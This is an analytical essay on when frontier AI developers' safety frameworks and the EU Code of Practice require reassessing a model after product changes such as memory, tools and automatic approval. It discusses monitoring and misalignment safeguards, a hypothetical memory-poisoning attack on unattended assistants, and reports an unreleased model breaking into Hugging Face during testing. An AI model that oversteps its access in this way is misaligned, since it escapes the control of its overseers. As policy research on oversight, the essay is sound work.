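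The scope of the reports could also include product changes. Under Section 3.1, the reports cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions", and launching a product is an action. The more detailed list of contents is organised around models, but it ends with any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". Anthropic could discuss a new agent product there if it decided that the product was material.

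The Responsible Scaling Officer lost the explicit power to order a comprehensive assessment when Anthropic dropped that assessment from its policy. Under version 3.4, the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The officer could therefore review a change such as giving an agent standing access to customers' email, or leave it to the product team, depending on whether they thought it was a deployment decision. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether such judgements were right.

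### What the Risk Reports have covered

In February, Anthropic described its Risk Report as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, not just a single model. It defined sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access to tamper with systems or decisions. For each of its four categories of risk, the report has a place for changes in mitigations since the previous report. It also describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. So Anthropic does look at tools and access when it considers misalignment.

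Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has sections on a review before internal deployment and on sandboxing, which confines what a model can reach on a computer. One of its main claims is that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through Anthropic's own. If that is right, giving an internal research agent more access deserves more attention than changing the permissions of a consumer product. It also means that outsiders won't see the changes Anthropic considers most important.

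The August report also shows what periodic reporting can catch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons hadn't run on platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Examining the weights wouldn't have revealed it, because the same model ran with the filters in some places and without them in others. The disclosure is good evidence both that Anthropic will report embarrassing facts about a deployment and that such facts can persist for eleven months first. Version 2.2 was in force for most of that time, so the old rules hadn't prevented the gap either.

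Outside reviewers can disagree with Anthropic about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

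Five days after that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model itself didn't meet the threshold. Anthropic can therefore decide whether it has met a threshold without a new model to test. In principle it could do the same after a major change to its agents, though the policy doesn't require it to.

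### A separate framework for the law

These commitments are all voluntary. Anthropic meets its duties under laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. It keeps them separate partly because the laws define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while the Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A product change could therefore matter under the compliance framework even if it doesn't matter under the policy.

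### The coding assistant under both versions

Suppose the hypothetical company had adopted Anthropic's policy before the month-eight update that gave its coding assistant memory, background work and automatic approval.

Under version 2.2, the model was due for a comprehensive assessment when the six months ran out, two months before the update, so the update didn't trigger it. If the company had shipped the same features in month four, only the Responsible Scaling Officer could have required a new assessment. The company might also have avoided an assessment in month eight if it had tested a stronger model in month five. Version 2.2 compares a model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment", so the company could argue that the older model in the assistant wasn't notably more capable and needed no test.

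A new assessment would have examined whether better scaffolds brought the model closer to thresholds for weapons or automated AI research. It might also have detected an effect of memory on long projects. There would have been little reason to examine automatic approval, because the original test already covered it.

Under version 3.4, the assistant's model is in scope for every Risk Report, and the company would have published at least one before the update. The update doesn't require an analysis between reports, since the company hasn't deployed a new model. The next regular report would have to mention automatic approval if an earlier report had relied on the approval step and the company considered the change noteworthy. It would cover memory and background work only if the company thought them material to a catastrophic risk. The company could reasonably conclude that they weren't, unless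 its customers included AI developers or governments that gave the assistant access to critical systems. Neither version of the policy is about harm as small as customers losing more files.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether a feature is important enough to reach them. If somebody on the product team decides it isn't, version 3.4 doesn't require them to write down why.

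## What makes OpenAI reassess a model or product?

Unlike Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists new product features as a possible reason to reassess an existing model. The clause includes several conditions, and whether a product change can meet them depends largely on how OpenAI has already rated the model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has separate rules for updating the reports that the company writes to meet its legal duties.

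### Deployments as well as models

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold in a category if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the system reaches Critical.

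OpenAI's staff record test results in a Capabilities Report. They also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.

Section 3.2 applies the framework to any "new or updated deployment" if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. Because the rule covers deployments, an update to a product built on an old model could qualify.

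If OpenAI has rated a model below High, the first condition is usually harder to meet. Memory or better tools might give the system a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, but automatic approval wouldn't, because it adds no ability. A model rated High has already reached a threshold, so only the second condition remains to be met, and a permission change could well meet it. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include requiring a person to approve an agent's actions, limiting its tools and credentials, and "limiting persistence or state". Automatic approval, new tools and memory would each loosen one of these safeguards.

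This matters for more products now than it did in April 2025, when OpenAI said even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it has since rated Astra Critical. The policy requires Safeguards Reports for such models, and a later product change could make those reports out of date.

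But those reports may not mention approval prompts. For a customer product at High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misuse. It requires safeguards against misalignment only when OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale internally, though OpenAI also lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" for any model at High or above. One early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment but found that the safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

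### The four examples

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that Section 3.2 covers. One is the ordinary case of a new model, and it covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3. OpenAI doesn't define "frontier", so a small, cheap new model may not count as one.

Another is any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. A system includes its scaffold, so a new agent built on an old model could count. But the frontier is presumably the best that existing systems can do, and many products can improve a great deal without reaching it. For example, if a new scaffold raised a mid-range model's score on a set of hacking tasks from 40% to 60%, but OpenAI's best system already scored 70%, the frontier wouldn't move. An agent could also gain standing access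 to customers' files without advancing the frontier.

Of OpenAI's examples, "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" best fits product changes. OpenAI mentions letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, and adding "significant new features". The change must also make the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable".

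The word "significant" excludes minor features. The Capabilities Report will also still apply after many major features are added, because OpenAI says it tests with the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. But a thorough capability test is no reason to think the Safeguards Report still applies.

Comparing a change with the existing Safeguards Report has an advantage over comparing it with the previous release, because an honest comparison would count together all the small features released one at a time since the report. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "significant" refers to each change or to the total.

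The remaining example covers incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, so its weights are new. "Incremental updates" could include new software around the same weights, but the footnote covers only models that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized (stored with less precise weights). If the parent model was below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. Such a reason can arise only after someone tests the new version or notices something odd in use.

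### Who settles the unclear cases

When it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can also make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. The framework doesn't specify who must refer a product change to the group. If a product manager sees no ambiguity, the group may never hear about the change, and there would be no decision to document. Any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, but they would have to know about the change and suspect it needed a review.

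Before deployment, every "covered model" must go through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI switches from "deployment" to "model" in this requirement, which leaves some room to argue that an unchanged model has already been tested. After the tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse existing ones. It commits to publishing results only for "major deployments", a term it doesn't define.

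### The trigger in the 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a broader trigger for changes in capability. OpenAI committed to running evaluations "continually", as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including before, during and after training. This included whenever effective compute more than doubled, compared with a fourfold increase in Anthropic's 2025 policy, or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The testing team also had to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, though any of them could change the interval.

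In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, the team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and uses it to update its forecasts. It now expects cybersecurity risk to reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The team asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI stops developing that model until it has adequate protections. The prompting discovery leads to a review before the model has launched or finished training, though the forecast risk still comes from a new model.

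Version 2 contains neither the twofold rule nor the monthly report, and its list of key changes doesn't mention their removal. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities without as much training, and that more frequent releases called for tests it could run faster. This may partly explain why it dropped a rule based on compute.

The old wording was better suited to gradual progress, such as a year of small scaffold improvements, each too minor to count as a new feature. But it applied only when capability changed, so it would not have covered a looser permission default. Version 2 can cover that change if the new default makes a Safeguards Report inapplicable.

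### What follows from a lower bound

OpenAI designs its tests to approximate the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. A result above a threshold is therefore more conclusive than one below it, since a model that fails a dangerous task in a test might have completed it with a better scaffold.

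How much this matters depends on how far below the threshold the model scored. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Suppose an indicative threshold is 60% and a model scores 50%. If better scaffolds later add 5 points, the original conclusion still holds, but if they add 15, the same weights exceed the indicative threshold. Fifteen points is about the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The gain over a good test scaffold would usually be smaller, but nobody can know that in advance.

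Under version 2, OpenAI incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, follows developments in elicitation, and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". The framework doesn't specify the size of any margin or a date for reassessment. Reassessing evaluations could mean retesting deployed models or just designing better tests for the next one. The lower-bound statement is a strong argument for retesting on a schedule, as Anthropic did until 2026, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't set one.

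In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeats the statement and adds a commitment to "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the same approach with Astra. The company tightened its security controls because it couldn't rule out the Critical level, before concluding that the model met the threshold.

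This was a sensible way to allow for uncertainty, but it happened before Astra's release. Unless someone repeats the tests, the original margin must also cover every scaffold people build while the model is in use.

### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework and promised to revise the framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework.

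As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a version 3. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards during research, internal use and external deployment. Until version 3 appears, Section 3.2 remains the best guide to which product changes OpenAI has promised to assess.

Some of the protections that OpenAI introduced in August depend on whether a model has tools. OpenAI introduced them after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

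OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

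Under this rule, the monitoring requirement applies as soon as someone gives Astra a tool, so nobody has to decide whether the tool is a significant new feature. This avoids much of the judgement in Section 3.2. Monitoring detects harmful behaviour as it happens, but it can't replace an assessment of whether the product should have the tool.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has a much lower threshold for harm, since it includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also adds manipulation and loss of control as risk categories.

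OpenAI's rule on integrations describes product changes better than most of Section 3.2 because it refers to risk as well as capability. Giving an assistant standing access to important servers could "materially increase risk" even if the model's test scores stay the same. If the change undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks, OpenAI would update the Model Report, but only for a model subject to the EU's AI Act. The document contains no similar promise for models that fall only under California's law.

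Another clause could make the rule more precise. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Those conditions could serve as triggers for reassessing that model. For example, if the justification relies on a person approving each action, automatic approval is an obvious condition to list. The clause will be useful only if OpenAI's staff think of the right conditions and someone checks new products against them.

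Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable frontier models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- OpenAI considers the model "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code

The exemption for unchanged capabilities is the biggest problem for product changes. If an update gives an agent much broader permissions but no new abilities, the six-month check needn't lead to a new report, and only the rule on integrations could require one. The exemption for an upcoming release depends on a plan that could slip, and the older model may stay in use after its successor arrives. A model that is no longer among OpenAI's most capable isn't subject to the check, even if many products still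 run on it.

OpenAI could use its optional lighter evaluations to fill some of these gaps. It says it might run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A major new integration could be such a reason, but OpenAI hasn't committed to running the evaluations.

### The coding assistant under both documents

Suppose the hypothetical company had adopted OpenAI's two documents. Its month-eight update is clearly an "updated deployment", and memory and background running are probably significant new features. But the company had already found the model below every threshold with a strong scaffold and free use of commands, so automatic approval is no reason to expect a different result. The reasons to reassess are memory and eight months of progress in scaffolding. If the original scores were far below the thresholds, the company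 could reasonably decide that Section 3.2 didn't apply. If they were close, its equivalent of the Safety Advisory Group should decide, but someone would have to refer the question to the group first.

The case for reassessment would be much stronger if the company had originally rated the model High in cybersecurity. If its Safeguards Report relied on users approving each command and on the assistant keeping nothing between sessions, the report would no longer match the product, because the update removes both protections. The company would then have to review its safeguards before shipping the update, even though the weights are identical and the model may be no more capable.

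Under the Frontier Governance Framework, if the EU's AI Act covers the model, the company must consider whether the update materially increases the risk of very large harms. The damage from an assistant erasing one customer's files would be far below the $1 billion level. An attacker who planted the same malicious instruction in the memory of thousands of unattended assistants might do far more damage. The company would have to judge whether such an attack was plausible enough to undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. If it decided the attack wasn't plausible enough, the next six-month check would come in month twelve, and the company could skip a new report on the ground that the model's capabilities hadn't materially changed.

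## What makes Google DeepMind and other developers reassess a model?

Google DeepMind ties reassessment more closely to training than OpenAI does. When a round of training finishes, it checks whether the later version of the model needs a full assessment, so a change only to a product doesn't trigger this check. Meta lists new tools and scaffolding among its reasons for a new report. Microsoft and xAI also retest their models after a fixed period, even if nothing has changed.

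### Google DeepMind's two-part test

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. At these levels, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new version also added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, for harm that is significant but not severe.

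Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs a full assessment of how close the model is to these levels. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the remaining risk. A later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it meets two conditions:

- it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance
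- Google DeepMind believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable

Google DeepMind screens a version when its post-training run finishes to see whether it meets the first condition. Post-training follows pretraining and teaches a model skills such as following instructions and using tools. The screening covers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second condition, Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

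This is a sensible way to handle frequent new checkpoints (saved states of a model's weights). But connecting an existing model to email involves no post-training run, so the framework doesn't set a point at which to run the check. Google DeepMind could run one anyway, since it describes the checks as "typically" following post-training, but it hasn't promised to.

Google DeepMind treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and it promises more testing only for new versions. A new scaffold around an old checkpoint doesn't seem to count as a new version. It's less clear whether a mode that lets a model reason for longer counts as one, which is relevant to the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think.

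### One condition became two

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a further assessment whenever a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google DeepMind explained that such a change might have altered the model's risks or undermined the reasons for accepting them. Version 3.1 made part of that explanation a second condition for further assessment.

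Suppose a new version of a model scores 65% on a coding benchmark, up from 50%, and Google DeepMind considers that a material increase. Under version 3.0 of its safety framework, the company had to do a further assessment. Under version 3.1, it can skip the full assessment if it believes the model is still far enough from any dangerous level.

There is a good argument for this, because a model that has become much better at translating Welsh shouldn't need a new round of weapons tests. But Google DeepMind must now judge whether an improvement could be dangerous before it runs the tests designed to measure the danger. The lighter tests would help with that judgment, but they are optional.

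Version 3.1 is broader in one respect because it has no cut-off, whereas the old duty ended when Google DeepMind retired the model or deployed a more capable one. This could matter for products that keep running on an older model. The change log doesn't list either revision specifically, only more detail on risk management.

An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall, especially for its tracked levels and stricter security standard. But it found the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. The second condition illustrates this reliance because it depends on what Google DeepMind believes, and the framework doesn't specify who has to form that belief.

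### Testing the systems people will probably build

When Google DeepMind runs a full assessment, it aims to test the model with suitable scaffolding, extra computing power while the model is answering, and other enhancements, so that the tests also cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Version 3.0 had a similar clause, but without the extra computing power or the link to specific threats.

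This clause partly makes up for the missing trigger, provided the testers correctly predict what people will build. Their prediction has to stay accurate until the next full assessment, and Google DeepMind sets no date for that assessment. It does set alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next assessment. It may also test more often if progress is shrinking this margin, but it isn't required to.

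The choice of threats also limits which scaffolds the testers try. A test for cyberattacks would probably include hacking tools but might not include a year of notes about one customer's software.

A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical levels if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind expects such acceleration to come from models integrated with workflows, not from a model alone, so an unchanged model could reach this level if researchers found a better way to use it. A check after post-training wouldn't catch that, but Google DeepMind may also use information about its own research progress, which is a more promising way to notice the change.

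Models that have already reached a dangerous level get more scrutiny. Google DeepMind's governance function must accept the remaining risk before any external deployment of such a model, and may consider how widely the model will be available. A new agent product could count as another deployment, although the glossary defines deployments as model releases. Google DeepMind also promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but doesn't specify how often. These assessments could take new tools into account, because the framework lists limiting a model's affordances as one possible safeguard against such risks.

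### Tools and scaffolds at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, has the clearest rule on product changes among these frameworks. Meta promises a preparedness report, with a risk assessment and test results, for each frontier release. Frontier releases include existing models with significant changes that materially increase their capabilities in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control. Meta's examples include code execution tools, automated research and agent scaffolding.

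Meta also promises to update a report promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters its risk assessment. One example is deploying the model "with more affordances relative to prior versions". Meta's illustration is a move from a closed deployment to an open release, a far bigger step than letting an assistant send email. But because this rule is about risk, a looser permission default could require an updated report even if it didn't make the system more capable.

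Meta makes an exception for non-material changes, including new tools and scaffolding. It presumes the modified model keeps its risk rating, and it requires no new report. Meta doesn't define "material" with a number, and a small improvement can matter a lot when a model is close to a threshold.

Its cybersecurity tests show why. A model stays in the lowest risk category, "moderate or lower", if it scores below 75% on every category of simple hacking challenges. The score is pass@10, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model solves every challenge in a category with the same probability p on each attempt, then:

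pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If the success rate of a single attempt rises from 10% to 13%, the score rises from about 65% to about 75%. A scaffold that adds those three percentage points could therefore take a model past the threshold. Meta would then have to rate that deployment "high" provisionally and hold it back until it had tested the model on harder challenges. A product team could easily consider a three-point gain immaterial and never run the test.

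Meta reduces this danger by first testing the model with a scaffold optimised for the task and ample compute. It also reads the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. Most product scaffolds probably wouldn't outperform that setup at launch, though a later one might.

Meta would review some product changes before a full release. It must do a preliminary assessment before trying a version on a limited share of users if that version is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones. Meta also has a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, so people outside the product team may see a change too. The framework doesn't specify whether those reviewers apply the rules on preparedness reports. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the reports themselves.

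### Fixed intervals at Microsoft and xAI

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares a name with OpenAI's document, Microsoft screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It does this several times during development and again before deployment, then repeats the screening at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and "tooling".

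This resembles the six-month condition that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, which also didn't depend on anyone judging a new tool significant. But a repeat test can only show the effect of better tools if the testers use them, and a feature launched the day after a screening could go six months before the next one.

Microsoft assesses a model more deeply if it shows frontier capabilities in the screening. For this assessment, it connects the model to the tools and plugins that will maximise its performance, and may have several agents work together. It repeats the deeper assessment if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially. Both of its examples concern fine-tuning. One is the ability to fine-tune the model, which a company can offer customers without changing the weights itself. New memory or permissions could count too, but Microsoft doesn't mention them.

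Microsoft also screens a model again if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. A scaffold uses no training computation, so adding one could never meet this condition, however much it improved the system.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of the company's frontier models at least once a year. In between, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations, for example if a model's use or integrations into its systems materially increase risk. The wording is nearly the same as OpenAI's, probably because both companies draw on the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI uses it for a rule on updating reports, however, while xAI uses it only for optional evaluations.

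xAI clearly recognises that scaffolds matter. It considers frontier models in "agentic harnesses", another name for agent scaffolds, already capable enough to give attackers meaningful help. That makes a year a long time to leave a new agent product without a mandatory assessment.

The table compares these texts with three others. The entries for Amazon, NVIDIA and Naver come from the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, which had no criterion for whether a product launch triggers reassessment.

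| Developer | Triggering event | Fixed interval | Scaffolds in testing | Deployment change as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | First external deployment; later versions that meet both conditions | None | Yes, to reflect systems people will probably build | Not named |
| Meta | New model; major update; significant change that materially raises dangerous capabilities | None | Yes, with a scaffold optimised for the task | Yes, including tools, scaffolds and affordances |
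| Microsoft | Several stages of development; deployment; material change in risk profile | Six months, for screening | Yes, with tools and multiple agents | Partly; the examples concern fine-tuning |
| xAI | Wider deployment; other events are optional triggers | One year, for a full assessment | Yes, in agentic cybersecurity tests | Optional |
| Amazon | Not graded | No credit for a regular schedule | Partial credit for elicitation | Not graded |
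| NVIDIA | Not graded | No credit for a regular schedule | No credit for elicitation | Not graded |
| Naver | Sixfold increase in performance | Three months | No credit for elicitation | Not graded |

### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for discretionary wording. Two people did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

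One criterion covers how often a developer repeats its evaluations. To get full marks, a developer must retest regularly with the best available elicitation, to account for improvements since the last test. It must also set the frequency by both time and training compute, and justify that frequency. Anthropic scored 100%, Naver 90%, Microsoft 75%, G42 and Magic 50%, and Google DeepMind 10%. The other six, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero.

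This seems to conflict with METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies have a commitment on timing, since at least three of those nine must have scored zero here. The results probably differ because METR recorded whether a policy had any such commitment, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule.

Anthropic earned its perfect score on this criterion for conditions that it has since dropped. The criterion makes up only 1.25% of the total under the published weights, so losing all the credit for it would barely change Anthropic's overall score. A framework's overall grade is therefore poor evidence of when the developer has to retest a model.

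The criterion is also an imperfect measure of how well a framework covers product changes. Meta's current rule on tools and scaffolding would probably score low because it sets no schedule. Naver scored 90% for frequency but zero for elicitation, so it could test often and still miss capabilities that a good scaffold would reveal.

A more relevant criterion is whether a developer monitors changes outside the model, such as better scaffolding or a different group of users, as triggers for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, followed by Meta with 25%. No other developer scored more than 10%. But Google DeepMind earned its score partly for considering its own progress in AI research, which isn't the same as checking each new product.

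Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had published in their frameworks, and a company could do more or less than it promises. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They graded whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. They disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

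Several of the texts have changed since then. xAI's zero for frequency, for example, doesn't reflect its current promise of a yearly assessment. The scores are more useful for showing which commitments were rare than for ranking the companies today.

### The coding assistant under Google DeepMind's and Meta's rules

If the hypothetical company had adopted Google DeepMind's framework before its month-eight update, the update would not have triggered the screening check, because it added memory, background running and automatic approval without a post-training run. If someone had run the check anyway, the model's size and origin would have been the same as before, and so would its benchmark scores, unless the testers had added the new memory.

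The second condition would be even harder to meet. Google DeepMind accepted the model's risks because the model was below every threshold, and it considers such models acceptable for deployment. Automatic approval doesn't undermine that reasoning. Eight months of scaffold improvements might undermine it if the original scores were close to a threshold, but the framework doesn't require anyone to check whether they have.

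If the model had already reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the company would have needed to accept the remaining risk before deploying it. The update might then count as a new external deployment that needs approval. But the company could argue that it had already released the model and was only changing the product around it.

Under Meta's framework, the company would have to decide whether memory and background running materially increase the assistant's ability to do something dangerous, such as hacking. Memory could plausibly do so because an assistant with notes can avoid repeating failed approaches, whereas pass@10 treats ten attempts as independent. Meta must produce a new preparedness report if the increase is material; otherwise, the assistant keeps its old rating.

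Automatic approval would come under the separate rule on affordances. The company could argue that its assessment of hacking risk still holds because the original test covered this change. Its argument would be weaker for loss of control if the earlier report relied on users noticing when the assistant misbehaved. In that case, the company should update the report even if the assistant does no better on any test.

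## Does the law require reassessment when a product changes?

The European Union comes closest to legally requiring developers to reassess a model after a product change. Most leading Western developers have signed an EU code of practice that can require them to repeat their risk assessment when a model gets new tools, less human oversight or a new integration. US state laws are narrower. California and Illinois require a new report for a new or substantially modified model, and New York's rule is probably similar. An update that doesn't change the model's weights probably wouldn't count as a new model or a substantial modification.

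### What the EU code counts as a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

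The chapter can cover product changes, even though it applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", because its definition of a model is broader than the weights. Versions of the same model can include "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safeguards. Connecting an assistant to email therefore creates a new version under the code, even though the weights are identical.

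The code also lists affordances and other circumstances that can create systemic risk, including access to tools, the number of users and the "level of human oversight". Default permission settings help determine how much human oversight there is, so a company that makes approval automatic has changed an affordance. Memory isn't on the list, but the code separately lists the ability to learn new tasks, which memory could improve.

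### When a developer has to act

Before launch, a developer that follows the code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update it, after another full risk assessment, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

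- a condition has arisen that the developer had listed in the report as one that would invalidate its explanation
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through further training, "access to additional tools" or more computing power while it is answering
- the model's use or its integration into AI systems has changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
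- other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

The list includes tools and integrations as separate items, so a developer can't dismiss them just because there was no new training run. The last example could also cover a better scaffold, if it showed that the original tests had underestimated the model.

A developer normally has a reasonable amount of time to complete the update. But if it deliberately changes a model, it must finish both the assessment and the report before putting the change on the market. A company could argue that a scheduling feature changes its app and not its model. The code's definition of a model makes that argument harder for a new tool. Signatories are also supposed to interpret the code's terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

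The word "materially" is the weak point, because the code doesn't define it and the developer makes the first judgement. But a developer that decides a feature is immaterial should have some record of why. The code requires it to track key decisions in its risk assessment and maintain a detailed description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, so that it can give both to the AI Office on request. If the developer builds its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model inside them.

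Repeating the full assessment may be less work than it sounds, since the developer can reuse any part that is still appropriate. The tests in the assessment must match the expected use of the model, including the scaffolds and tools of any product the developer is planning or considering. A developer that intends to add memory should therefore test the model with memory before the first launch, which would leave less to do when the feature ships.

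The code's rule on lighter tests is weaker. Developers must run these tests throughout a model's life at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, affordances or several other measures. A developer must describe and justify its choice of trigger points, but it could use training milestones and leave out affordances.

### The six-month rule

A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report.

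The "and/or" is unfortunately ambiguous. On a strict reading, all three must be unchanged, so a new tool would end the exemption. On a lenient reading, unchanged capabilities would be enough, so a company could loosen permissions without having to update the report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the code into a sample company policy, uses "and" here. The strict reading fits the code's purpose better. The strict reading also has no materiality test, so even a fairly small change in affordances would end the exemption.

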